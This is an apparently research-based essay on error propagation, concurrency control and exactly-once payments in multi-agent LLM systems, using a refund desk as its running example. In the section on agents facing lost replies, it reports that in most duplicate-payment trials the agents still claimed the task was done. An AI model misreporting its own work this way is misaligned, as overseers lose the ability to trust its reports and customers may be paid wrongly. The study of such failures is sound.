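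Even a dead-letter queue can cause a loop. Spring's *Dead-Letter Queue Processing*, a guide for Java programmers, warns that failed messages sent back to their original queue can loop forever if the problem is permanent. Its example moves a message to a "parking lot" after three attempts. The system should move a case that exceeds its budget to a similar place and alert an employee. If the software drops the event instead, the loop stops, but the customer's complaint stays open with nobody working on it.

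## How an error spreads from agent to agent, and what stops it

A message can arrive complete and on time but contain a false statement. Suppose the intake agent misreads order 58213 as 58231, which belongs to a customer whose parcel the carrier lost. The evidence agent then collects the records for order 58231, and the decision agent proposes the full refund that those records justify. The proposal is wrong even though both later agents did their work properly.

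### The arithmetic of long chains

Suppose an insurance claim takes 50 steps and the agents get each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and any one of them spoils the claim, the agents process the whole claim correctly 0.99⁵⁰ of the time, or 60.5%. A check after each step that catches and repairs 80% of errors would cut the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2% and raise the success rate to 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90.5%.

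*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same assumptions to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen level. With 99% reliability per step, it falls to one half after 69 steps, and with 99.8%, after 346 steps. A small gain in reliability therefore allows a much longer process.

The insurance claim's 90.5% success rate rests on the optimistic assumption that every error the 80% check catches is repaired. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a computer's command line. They checked their work almost every time, but when a check exposed an error, they repaired it only 49% of the time on average. At that repair rate, the claim's success rate would be about 74%.

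The assumption that agents fail independently is even weaker, because agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same cases. This can make the chain more accurate. If all 50 steps failed on the same 1% of claims, 99% of claims would come out right. But a checker built on that model would probably fail on those claims too, so the shop couldn't count on it to catch 80% of the errors.

Later agents also treat earlier output as fact. If the intake agent records the wrong order number, the later agents can do their own work accurately and still handle the wrong order.

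### Shared mistakes and false agreement

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, describes three ways a group of agents can go wrong together.

In a cascading reliability failure, one agent's mistake carries over into the next agent's work. Reid and colleagues give an invented example in which a forecasting agent reads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. They recommend planting such an error in a test copy of the system, adding up what it would have cost, and timing how long a manager takes to trace it to the chart.

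In a monoculture collapse, agents fail together because they use the same or similar models. Five fraud-detection agents might all miss a new scheme, and their agreement would make the transactions look safe. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) found that each model it tested had its own typical errors. Mistral's model stood out for errors such as miscalculating refunds and inventing flight details. If every agent handling refunds used that model, the reviewer would probably miscalculate too.

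Conformity bias arises when agents read each other's answers. One agent states an error in a confident tone, others agree, and each agreement makes the next more likely, even if no agent was very sure at the start. A company can tell conformity from monoculture by giving the agents the same cases separately and then together. Errors that appear even when the agents work separately probably come from the model they share, while errors that appear only after they read each other's answers come from conformity.

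Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement. If the first accepts a false statement with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂)).

Suppose two models check the same statements, and each accepts 10% of the false ones. If their errors are independent, both models accept 1% of the false statements. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 4.2%, about four times as many.

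The figure of 0.36 is the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family, using one method of reading a model's judgement from its internal activity. They tested 15 open models on true and false statements. Between models of different families, the correlation was 0.26. Despite the lower correlation, both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of the false statements, compared with 9.8% for pairs from one family. With a second method, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a shop choosing a reviewer should consider a model's accuracy before its developer.

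Adding reviewers also helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much independent information as two votes.

### A model of how one falsehood spreads

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of a false statement much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease. It represents the agents as a network, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. An agent counts as having adopted the statement if it repeats the statement or reaches a conclusion that depends on it, but not if it mentions the statement only to reject it.

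The model's two main quantities are β, the chance that an agent which has adopted the false statement passes it to a given reader in one round, and δ, the chance that an agent drops the statement again. An agent that reads k agents that hold the statement adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 for agents that all read one another, so one agent that holds the statement would convince a reader 37% of the time, and four would do so 84% of the time.

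While few agents have adopted the statement, it tends to spread to more of them if βρ(A) is greater than δ. Here ρ(A) is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the network's connection matrix A, and it measures how strongly the network feeds back into itself. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another and 1 for two agents that read only each other.

For a strictly one-way chain it is 0, so the criterion predicts no lasting growth, although a falsehood can still travel from the first agent to the last. The refund desk would therefore pass until somebody let the decision agent send cases back for more evidence. It would then almost certainly fail, because the estimates of δ were between 0 and 0.025, meaning that agents hardly ever dropped a falsehood once they had adopted it. The criterion is useful as a warning about loops, but passing it doesn't prove that a chain is safe. Xie and colleagues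 call the criterion a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

To test the model, researchers gave the first agent in each of six popular frameworks one plausible falsehood. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted it by the end, even where some agents were there to review the work.

In two frameworks with a central supervisor, the infection rate was 100% when the falsehood started with the supervisor, but 10% and 16% when it started with a worker. Correcting the falsehood early helped. At step 2, there was one round of contaminated work to undo, and by step 6 there were almost four.

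In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted falsehoods into ordinary messages. The falsehoods usually reached the final result when they were disguised to look credible, but rarely when they were stated plainly. An agent's mistake is probably more like a disguised falsehood, since the agent writes it in the same tone as everything else.

### Predicting the damage from single agents

Testing a whole system with every possible error would take a long time, so Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tried to predict the results of such tests from measurements of each agent. Their method, REPA, runs the same task twice, once normally and once with an error introduced. Another model compares each agent's input and output across the two runs and scores the differences from 0 to 1 for four kinds of error, including factual errors and fabrications.

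REPA then estimates how much a change in earlier messages alters what each agent reads, and how much a change in what the agent reads alters what it writes. It multiplies these effects along each path through the workflow and adds the results. With a single kind of error, if the evidence agent passed on 90% of a change and the decision agent passed on half of what it received, 45% of the change would reach the proposal.

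Yu and colleagues tested REPA on six workflows with three Qwen models. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 means all the conditions were in the right order, compared with 0.47 for a regression that went straight from the initial error to the final output. REPA predicted the size of the effects only slightly better than the regression, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. A shop could use REPA to decide which handoff to protect first, but not to forecast how many refunds will be wrong.

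Another result from the same experiments may matter more for the refund desk. When Yu and colleagues put a factual error into the input that all the agents shared, the accuracy of final answers fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when they put it into one agent's input.

This seems to conflict with *From Spark to Fire*, where one falsehood spread through nearly every system, but the experiments were different. Xie and colleagues introduced the falsehood through the first agent and counted the agents that repeated or relied on it. Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and the agents they didn't tamper with still had a correct copy of the input. The most likely explanation is that an error does most of its damage when no downstream agent has anything to compare it with.

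Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose where to intervene. They disabled some agents, which cut accuracy from 32% to 17%. Restoring only the agent chosen using REPA brought accuracy back to 31%. In another test, they gave retrieved documents to one agent, also chosen using REPA. This raised accuracy by 19 points on average and used 16% more tokens.

The measurements take some effort. Yu and colleagues settled on about 100 samples as a practical default, and a company would presumably have to measure again whenever it changed the model. Engineers also need to know the workflow in advance, so the method suits a fixed process better than agents that choose their own next step.

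### Where errors shrank

Passing work along a chain of agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and gave each a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that reference facts supported less well. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

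They also traced individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected a false claim | 35.2% |
| Kept a false claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened a false claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted a claim | 11.4% |
| Made a false claim worse | 7.3% |
| Distorted or removed a true claim | 3.8% |
| Changed the meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Corrections were almost five times as common as amplified errors. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, because agents removed or blurred true details along with false ones. A single agent scored 0.792, or 0.815 with retrieved documents. At a refund desk, a cautious agent might delete "Customer had paid for express delivery" because it saw no proof. The summary would then contain fewer unsupported claims, but the customer would lose €15.

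Part of the improvement may come from the order of the models rather than from revision. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score matches that of the first position to six decimal places, and Llama 3's matches that of the third. GPT-5.3 therefore seems always to have gone first and Llama 3 last, so the score could have fallen because Llama 3 makes fewer unsupported claims. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. Both scores are clearly lower than the 0.418 GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first, so revision probably helps, but less than the main result suggests.

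These agents had a better chance of correcting errors than the refund desk's agents do. They had access to the original question and every earlier answer. Their training had also given them some information about photosynthesis, whereas no model's training can tell it when a particular bicycle rack arrived.

### Tracing every claim

Xie and colleagues also built a check that sits between the agents and examines each message before delivery. It works like this:

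1. It splits the message into single claims and compares each one with a record of claims already confirmed.
2. If a confirmed claim supports the new one, the check lets it through.
3. If a confirmed claim contradicts it, the check returns the message to the sender with the evidence and asks for a correction.
4. If neither applies, the check either passes the claim on with a warning label or looks for outside evidence, depending on the setting.

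At the refund desk, "the parcel never arrived" would contradict the carrier's delivery date, and the message would go back to the evidence agent. The table compares the three settings with a simpler method in which agents review their own messages. The figures are averages over three frameworks and several kinds of inserted falsehood:

| Method | Falsehood kept out of the final result | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
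|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Claim check, uncertain claims get a label | 89% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Claim check, verifies uncertain claims from influential agents | 93% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Claim check, verifies all uncertain claims | 94% | 57,610 | 218 |

The lightest setting gives most of the benefit, and an extra minute hardly matters in a case that lasts two weeks. However, in LangGraph, one of the three frameworks, that setting blocked only 58% of one type of disguised falsehood, a weakness not visible in the averages.

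The check needed to block bad claims to be effective. When Xie and colleagues let it detect them but not stop them, it kept the falsehood out in 3.1% of runs, barely more than the 2.2% with no protection. A dashboard that flags doubtful claims while the agents keep working would probably do little good.

The check depends heavily on its confirmed record. If a false claim gets into that record, the check will send back the true claim that contradicts it. The check also can't detect omissions, such as a missing sentence about express delivery.

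### Going back to independent sources

The experiments by Yu and colleagues suggest that later agents should have access to information other than the previous agent's summary. At the refund desk, the decision agent could open the carrier's record and the shop's order. This requires a few extra lookups per case, and somebody has to decide which source takes precedence when they conflict.

Sources often look more independent than they are. The carrier's tracking page and the delivery record the carrier sends to the shop probably both come from the same scan at the depot. If the driver scanned the wrong parcel, they will agree and both be wrong. The customer's account is generally less reliable, but it doesn't depend on that scan.

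Independent records also don't help an agent that looks up the wrong order. Ordinary code could catch the intake agent's mistake by checking that order 58231 belongs to the customer who complained.

### Reviewers with a clean context

Cognition found that its code reviewer worked best when it had seen none of the writer's earlier work. A controlled experiment only partly supports this. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had a model review its own work. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of warnings that were right. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, a first review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%. The difference between the first two scores was not significant. Repeating a review in the same session therefore seems to be a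 mistake, but it is uncertain whether a clean context improves a single review.

A second review may catch more errors if a different model does it. Song (2026) tested this on the same errors in *When Does a Second Model Help?*. One review by the original model and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song also could not fully verify some records of the original model's reviews.

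How much review helps depends largely on whether the reviewer can test the claim. An agent can redo a calculation, but it can't work out a delivery date by reasoning alone. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), agents worked on 31 mathematics problems with tools that sometimes returned false results. Requiring them to pause and reflect recovered much of the lost accuracy. In *From Spark to Fire*, agents that reviewed their own messages stopped few of the disguised falsehoods.

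*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests having the reviewer write down how a proposed action could be wrong before testing anything, so that it looks in the right place. In 11% of this system's failures, its checks had missed the faulty application entirely, compared with 53% for a rival system. The most common failure, however, was a required change that the agent never proposed, which left the reviewer with nothing to review. To catch such omissions, the refund desk would need a separate list of what every finished case must contain.

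### Removing handoffs

A fact that never passes through an agent's summary can't pick up an error there. The shop could carry the order number from the web form to the payment request in a fixed field, so no agent would have to copy it. This takes very little work and would have prevented the mistake with order 58231, unless the customer typed the wrong number.

Merging agents, as in the design with one acting agent, goes further, but it reduces the shop's separation of duties and gives that agent a longer history to read. It also doesn't prevent the agent's own errors. If the agent misreads the order number on day 1, it may rely on its own note on day 11, as another agent would have. Kim and colleagues' error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones, don't show how much a shop would gain by merging agents, because they aren't ratios of failed tasks.

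### Whether longer chains are inherently worse

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes the independent compounding of errors as a useful starting assumption, not a confirmed law. It predicts that runs will either go well or derail completely, and says researchers can't yet reliably tell what will trigger a derailment. If that is right, a business should put more effort into spotting derailed cases early than into cutting every step's error rate by a fraction of a percent.

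None of the experiments so far isolates the effect of chain length. Jamshidi and colleagues changed the model along with the agent's position in the chain, and Xie and colleagues inserted the falsehoods deliberately. A better test would send the same few thousand complaints through chains of one, three, five and nine agents, with the same model, tools and total token budget. It would count the errors that the agents make by themselves, including true facts that they drop. Every agent could open the original records in half of the runs, while in the other half each would get only the previous agent's summary.

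If each added handoff lowered the success rate by a similar factor even when agents could read the records, longer chains would be inherently worse, and companies should use as few agents as they can. But if the success rate fell only when agents relied on summaries, the number of agents would matter much less than what each one can read.

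## What goes wrong when agents update shared records at the same time

An agent can also act on a fact that was true when it read it but has changed since. Suppose that on day 11, the customer closes a bank account and updates the refund details while the payment agent is preparing the transfer:

| Time | Payment agent | Account on file |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05:10 | reads the customer's record | ends in 1187 |
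| 10:05:20 | checks the approval and drafts the transfer | ends in 1187 |
| 10:06:00 | is still drafting | customer changes it to 4402 |
| 10:07:30 | sends €60 to 1187 | ends in 4402 |

The €60 went to a closed account even though nobody made a mistake. Security researchers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the idea to agents, which normally act as if nothing has changed since their last action.

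Ordinary programs have this gap too, but theirs is much shorter. If a program needs 10 milliseconds between reading and paying and the agent needs 140 seconds, a change at a random moment is 14,000 times as likely to fall into the agent's gap. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are failures of concurrency control, the methods databases use to keep simultaneous users from interfering with each other. Letting only one agent make changes wouldn't have prevented the problem with this refund, because the customer changed the record.

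### Four anomalies

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defines four errors that can result from timing alone. At the refund desk, they might look like this:

- **Stale read.** An agent reads a value, somebody changes it, and the agent then acts on the old one, as in the payment above.
- **Vanished or changed tool.** The shop replaces its refund tool while the agent is drafting. The new version expects cents, so the agent's "60" pays 60 cents.
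- **Dependence on a retracted decision.** The evidence agent withdraws its summary because it described another order, but the €60 proposal based on it stays in the supervisor's queue.
- **Effects in the wrong order.** The payment agent sends the refund and then closes the case. The closure takes effect first, and the payment service refuses to pay on a closed case.

Khan reproduced the last anomaly in the agent framework LangGraph, using five tools that had to run in order, from creating a database to directing live traffic to it. GPT-4o-mini requested several tools at once in all 30 turns. LangGraph ran them simultaneously, and in 22 turns they took effect out of order. The conversation log still listed the results in the right order, so a developer reading it would not have noticed the problem. Khan simulated the tools' delays, so the 22 turns don't show how often this would happen in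 practice. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided the problem by requesting one tool at a time.

### Lost updates in deer-flow and Letta

In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a record and each edits its own copy. Whichever saves last erases the other's change.

A similar error occurred in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance. In May 2026, a user reported that the to-do list was visible while the agents worked but disappeared when they finished. A later step had overwritten the list with an empty value, and LangGraph, which deer-flow runs on, keeps the last value by default. Khan reproduced the bug with two to-dos, and both disappeared without an error. Both survived with a rule that merges updates into the list instead of overwriting it. But the rule then conflicted with another component that defined the same list differently, and removing the rule brought the bug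 back.

Khan found the same weakness in Letta, which lets several agents share a block of memory. In each of six rounds, four agents each added a step to a shared plan, and 18 of the 24 additions disappeared. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section.

### What order a bus provides

A message bus can prevent some of these errors by keeping events with the same key in order. If all changes to a customer's refund details go through one topic with the customer's number as the key, a program can apply them one at a time, and none will overwrite another by accident.

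That order doesn't extend across keys, so if the shop files approvals under the case number and account changes under the customer number, the payment agent could read the two in either order. Even under a single key, the account change would wait in the queue until the agent finished drafting. Yang and colleagues describe a similar failure in which one agent announces a plan, a second sends a correction, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. The bus also doesn't control the order in which the bank acts.

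Timestamps don't fully solve this, because clocks on different machines disagree slightly. In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a definition of order that needs no clocks. Event *a* "happened before" event *b* if one of these holds:

1. Both occurred in the same program, and *a* came first.
2. *a* was the sending of a message and *b* was its receipt.
3. A chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

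Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other, meaning that neither could have influenced the other. In the timeline, the customer's change and the payment are concurrent, even though they are 90 seconds apart, because no message carried the change to the payment agent in time. The supervisor's approval happened before the payment, because the agent read it. A remedy for stale reads therefore has to either get news of the change to whatever makes the payment before the payment is made, or delay the change until the payment is done.

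### Locking and checking

With locking, the payment agent reserves the customer's record before reading it and releases it after paying, so the customer's change has to wait 90 seconds. *The Case for Single-Version Concurrency Control in the Cloud* (2026) describes long transactions as a known problem for databases, because they hold locks or old versions of records and slow down the whole system.

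With a snapshot check, the agent works without a lock while the system notes which records the agent reads. If any of those records has changed by the time the agent tries to save its result, the system rejects the result and the agent has to redo the work.

Khan measured the costs on three small workloads. When three agents handled a support ticket, locking cost 1.6 times as much as no protection with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It cost little or nothing extra on the other two workloads. The snapshot check used about 8% more tokens on one workload, with no clear increase on the others. But on a workload with an editor and a reviewer, both methods discarded the reviewer's contribution in every session. A business would have to pay to redo that work, so some of the low figures understate the real cost.

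How many extra tokens the snapshot check uses depends mostly on how often it rejects an attempt. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, Khan found that the percentage increase in tokens was about 1.08 times the rejection rate, so rejecting one attempt in ten adds about 11%. If customers change their details mid-payment in one case in a thousand, the increase is negligible.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, tested agents that conflict much more often. In one of their examples, the first agent repairs services that run a faulty software version, while the second sets up a test copy of one of them. The first agent lists the services before the copy exists, and the second reads the software version before the repair. Both report success, but the copy runs the faulty version, which couldn't have happened if they had worked one after the other. Lyu and colleagues ran this pair in five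 ways:

| Coordination | Time | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | yes |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 s | no |
| Both at once, with locks | 53.1 s | yes |
| Both at once, redo after a conflict | 63.7 s | yes |
| Both at once, notify and repair | 32.8 s | yes |

Across ten pairs of tasks chosen to conflict, uncoordinated agents got the right result in 13% of trials. Using locks took longer than working in sequence because each agent waited for a record the other had locked, and one had to start over. Redoing work after a conflict used 1.83 times as many tokens as working in sequence.

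The last row is CoAgent, Lyu and colleagues' own method. It notifies an agent when something the agent has read changes. The agent then decides whether the change matters and, if so, repairs only the affected part. Over the ten pairs, CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as working in sequence and used 15% more tokens. In 5 of 100 trials, the notified agent wrongly judged the change irrelevant.

I doubt this is the right protection for a payment. CoAgent accepts any result that matches the order it gave the agents at the start. If the payment came first in that order, sending €60 to the old account would count as correct, even though the customer had already seen a confirmation of the new account and would expect the money to go there.

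### Checking at the moment of payment

Locks and redone work cause long delays mainly because a lock is held while the agent reasons, and redoing work repeats that reasoning. The payment service could instead let the agent draft without a lock, then lock the record for a few milliseconds to check it and register the payment. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making this check, using 16 operations such as restarting a job or granting somebody access.

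One option is to compare version numbers, which go up whenever anybody edits the record. This prevented every unsafe action in the main tests but also blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after a change. At the refund desk, a customer who corrected a phone number would hold up the refund. The other option is to test the conditions that matter, such as whether the account is still the one in the draft and the approval still stands. This blocked no safe actions, but it let through all five kinds of hazard that its conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval. The version check caught three of those five, so a shop that relies on conditions instead has to think of all of them in advance.

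The check and the action must also be inseparable. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) requires that a successful check stay protected until the system uses it. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change between a check and a separate write, 45.5% of trials had unsafe results, the same as with no check. With random timing, the gap was so short that unsafe results fell to 0.2% or less. Rechecking just before paying would therefore remove most of the risk, even if the check and the payment were separate steps.

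The version number is better tracked by the surrounding software than by the model. When the agents supplied the number themselves, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models misstated the number they had read. When the software stored it, no decisions led to unsafe writes. The information in a refusal also mattered. Agents that were told only that the version had changed, and were given a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried the unsafe action 48.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for agents that were told which condition had failed and shown the current value. These were all fairly small models, so a stronger one may well do better on both counts.

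A system can't check a read that it didn't log. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) presents a program that logs what each agent fetches and rejects results based on outdated records. With the checks on, none of 638 saved results relied on an outdated record, compared with 590 of 639 with them off. But on another workload, the log captured only 26.1% of the information the agents referred to in a single step, since much of it was already in their context. If the evidence agent copied the account number into its summary on day 5, the payment agent could use that copy on day 11 without opening the customer's record. The payment service should therefore take the account number from the record and ignore any number in the agent's request.

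### Tracking causes and ordering effects

The system has to record which earlier results each piece of work relied on, because neither a lock nor a version check on the proposal helps when somebody withdraws the evidence behind it. This record is much like a stored version of Lamport's chains. When the evidence agent withdraws its summary, the system also cancels the €60 proposal and anything based on it.

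Khan tested this in 600 sessions in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out, and a supervising agent could retract the plan. The supervisor retracted it in 120 sessions, or one in five. Without tracking, the second agent's work always remained in place after a retraction. The drawback of tracking was that all the work done in those sessions was cancelled. Cancelling a proposal is easy, but if the payment has already gone out, the shop has to recover the money.

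Software can keep effects in order by holding each action back until the earlier ones have finished. This removed all the reordering in Khan's LangGraph test, but the tools had to run one at a time. *Atomix* (2026) does something similar across agents by holding back outside effects, such as emails, until earlier work on the same resource is far enough along. CoAgent likewise delays any payment until every agent ahead of it has finished. That is sensible for agents that take minutes, but a refund shouldn't be held up by an unrelated case that is waiting six days for a supervisor.

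### How often agents collide

Khan ran 100 sessions of each of the three workloads with GPT-4o and found stale reads in 1%, 35% and 100% of them. The workloads' design produced the two extremes. In the 1% workload, a planner finished before an executor started, and in the 100% workload, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either could change it. The 35% comes from the support-ticket workload, which somewhat resembles a refund desk but is still one artificial test.

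A stale read doesn't always change the outcome. Khan repeated some of the affected decisions with the current value. The reviewer decided differently in all 43 cases, and an engineer resolving tickets did so in 18 of 33. The editor made the same decision in all 100 of its cases because it hardly used what it had read. A payment agent is more like the reviewer, since the account number goes straight into the transfer.

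Khan's analysis also assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, but real models vary from run to run. The mathematical proofs hold without this assumption, though the inference that a stale value caused a bad decision depends on it.

Evidence from real deployments is thin. In Cemri and colleagues' failure catalogue, 36.9% of the failures are misalignment between agents, which Yang and colleagues attribute to stale reads and inconsistent records. Khan searched 600 of the 1,242 public recordings behind that catalogue and found no stale reads. More than half of the recordings were in formats that Khan's software couldn't convert, and few of the rest had agents sharing records that they could change. The search is therefore weak evidence about a refund desk, where agents do share such records, but it counts against Yang and colleagues' explanation of the catalogued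 failures. Khan is also a single independent researcher who mostly tested software of Khan's own design.

A company can fairly easily measure how often its own customer records change between the agent's read and the payment. The payment service can log the version the agent read and the version on file when the money goes out, and the company can count the mismatches each week.

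## Carrying out an action once, and undoing it

The payment agent can't always determine whether it has paid, even with the right account and a valid approval. On day 11, it asks the bank to pay €60, and the request times out. The request may never have arrived, the bank may have paid but its reply got lost, or the bank may still be processing the payment. The agent gets no reply in any of these cases, so it can't distinguish them. The customer may receive €120 if the agent sends the request again, or nothing if it gives up.

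### How an idempotency key works

The standard remedy is to put an idempotency key in the request:

```
key:      case-4417-refund-1
order:    58213
amount:   60.00 EUR
```

The first time the bank receives this key, it makes the payment and stores the result under the key. If the same request arrives again, the bank returns the stored result and doesn't pay again. If the key arrives with a different amount, the bank rejects the request. The payment company Stripe uses these rules, and *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) copied them for a large test of how agents handle such failures.

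The key has to identify the refund and stay the same for every attempt. If the agent generates a new key when it retries, the bank will treat the request as a second refund.

Full refunds often need no key, because a payment service can refuse to refund a charge that it has already refunded in full. That check doesn't prevent repeated partial refunds, so the bank could pay the customer €60 four times before the total reached the original €240.

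### What agents do when no reply arrives

Li's test, called LIMBO, has six simulated services: billing, email, support tickets, social media posts, a database and software deployment. Agents carry out 12 kinds of task, such as billing several customers or refunding a duplicate charge, and LIMBO can make a chosen write go wrong in 12 ways. It then checks the task against a ledger of everything that actually happened. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

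Li ran 25,930 trials with nine models. Most used a minimal program around the model, and some used a production harness (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI). A harness is the software that passes a model's tool calls to outside services.

When a write had gone through but its acknowledgement was lost, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated it in only 0.5% of trials, because they usually checked before trying again. But they duplicated 56% of writes when the first request was still in progress, and 74% when the network delivered the request twice.

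The 74% figure depends more on the services than on the models. Eight of the nine models scored 74% or 75%, because double delivery causes no error and gives an agent no reason to check. The scores behind the 56% figure varied more, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7.

These results also look somewhat better than they otherwise would, because every task included an instruction to do each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could have resolved, mostly because of the weaker models.

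Li then let every write that needed a key accept one and left everything else unchanged. Agents attached keys in 98% of trials with a fault, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table shows the results for four models, one of them fairly weak:

| What went wrong | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Write succeeded, but the request timed out | 9% | 4% |
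| Write succeeded, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Request was still in progress | 61% | 9% |
| Request arrived twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first attempt or changed it on the second, for example by adding "-retry1". None of the 432 resends that reused the original key while the request was still in progress caused a duplicate. The refund desk should therefore have ordinary code create the key and attach it to every attempt.

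The choice of harness made little difference, but automatic retries made the results much worse. Many software libraries resend a failed request without first reporting the failure to the model. When Li added this behaviour, the share of trials in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

In 90% of the trials with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A shop that wants to count double refunds should therefore use the bank's records rather than the agents' reports. LIMBO's results can't be used to predict how many double refunds a shop will find, because Li chose when to cause faults.

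### Why checking first can't guarantee a single payment

An agent that checks the bank's records before resending seems careful enough. Li proves that it isn't, unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress. The proof compares two situations that begin with the same timeout:

1. In the first, the bank never received the request. An agent that always finishes the job must eventually send it again. Call the longest it waits before doing so T.
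2. In the second, the bank received the request and will pay after a delay δ. The payment will appear in the bank's records after a further lag of up to λ.
3. If δ is longer than T + λ, the records look the same in both situations until after the agent has resent the request.
4. The agent has the same information in both situations, so it also resends in the second. The bank then pays twice.

Suppose the payment agent always resends a request within ten minutes of a timeout if it finds no payment, and the bank's records lag by two minutes. If the bank carries out the original request 15 minutes after the timeout, the payment will be made twice, however often the agent checked before resending. A better model would have the same problem, because the missing information isn't in anything it can read.

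The agent can avoid this by asking somebody with access to the bank's internal records instead of finishing the job itself. In LIMBO, agents did this much more often when they couldn't look up a write. They asked the simulated operator in 87% of those trials and duplicated 13% of the writes. When they could look up a write that had no key, they usually trusted the result and duplicated about 30%. An incomplete list of recent payments can therefore lead to more duplicates than having no list.

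Telling a model that its writes will be checked can do similar harm. Li tested a protective program that told the model it would verify the outcome of a write before repeating it. The program's check couldn't detect requests that were still in progress either. When there were such requests, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in 3% of trials, down from 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

Waiting works if the bank guarantees a maximum delay. The agent waits for that delay plus the lag in the records, then checks. When requests took 90 seconds, a policy that assumed a two-minute limit succeeded in 99% of trials. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a policy that assumed a one-hour limit succeeded in only 84% of trials, and the average trial took 50 minutes. With keys attached by the surrounding software, 94% of trials succeeded, and the process took a minute and a half.

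A refund desk can wait much longer than that. If the bank guarantees that every request will settle or fail by the end of the next working day, the shop can check the following morning and lose one day of a two-week case.

### Why a key is enough

Li's second, shorter proof assumes that the bank carries out the request for each key at most once and returns the original result for every repeat. The agent keeps sending the request with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement.

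The original request, any network duplicate and every retry then carry the same key, so the bank pays at most once. The acknowledgement shows that it paid at least once, so it paid exactly once, however long the first request took.

The proof also assumes that the bank still has the key on record. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, point out that an expired key doesn't justify a retry. Suppose the bank stores keys for 24 hours and the shop's server fails on Friday evening. When the payment agent restarts on Monday, it may send the same key and cause a second payment. In a process that lasts weeks, code should check the key's age before each retry and pass the case to an employee if the key may have expired.

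When a service offers no keys, software can still help an agent decide whether to wait, check, continue with other work or ask a person. Zhu and colleagues gave two models a planning program's recommended next step. The agents reached a provably safe and complete result in 30 of 58 tests with this advice, and in 9 of 58 with only the evidence. Another program blocked unsafe actions in both conditions, so the advice mainly helped agents finish. But the planning program had a list of every possible outcome and delay, which a real bank is unlikely to supply.

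### What this means for a message bus

With at-least-once delivery, repeated payment requests are a normal part of recovery after a crash, and a workflow engine can cause them too.

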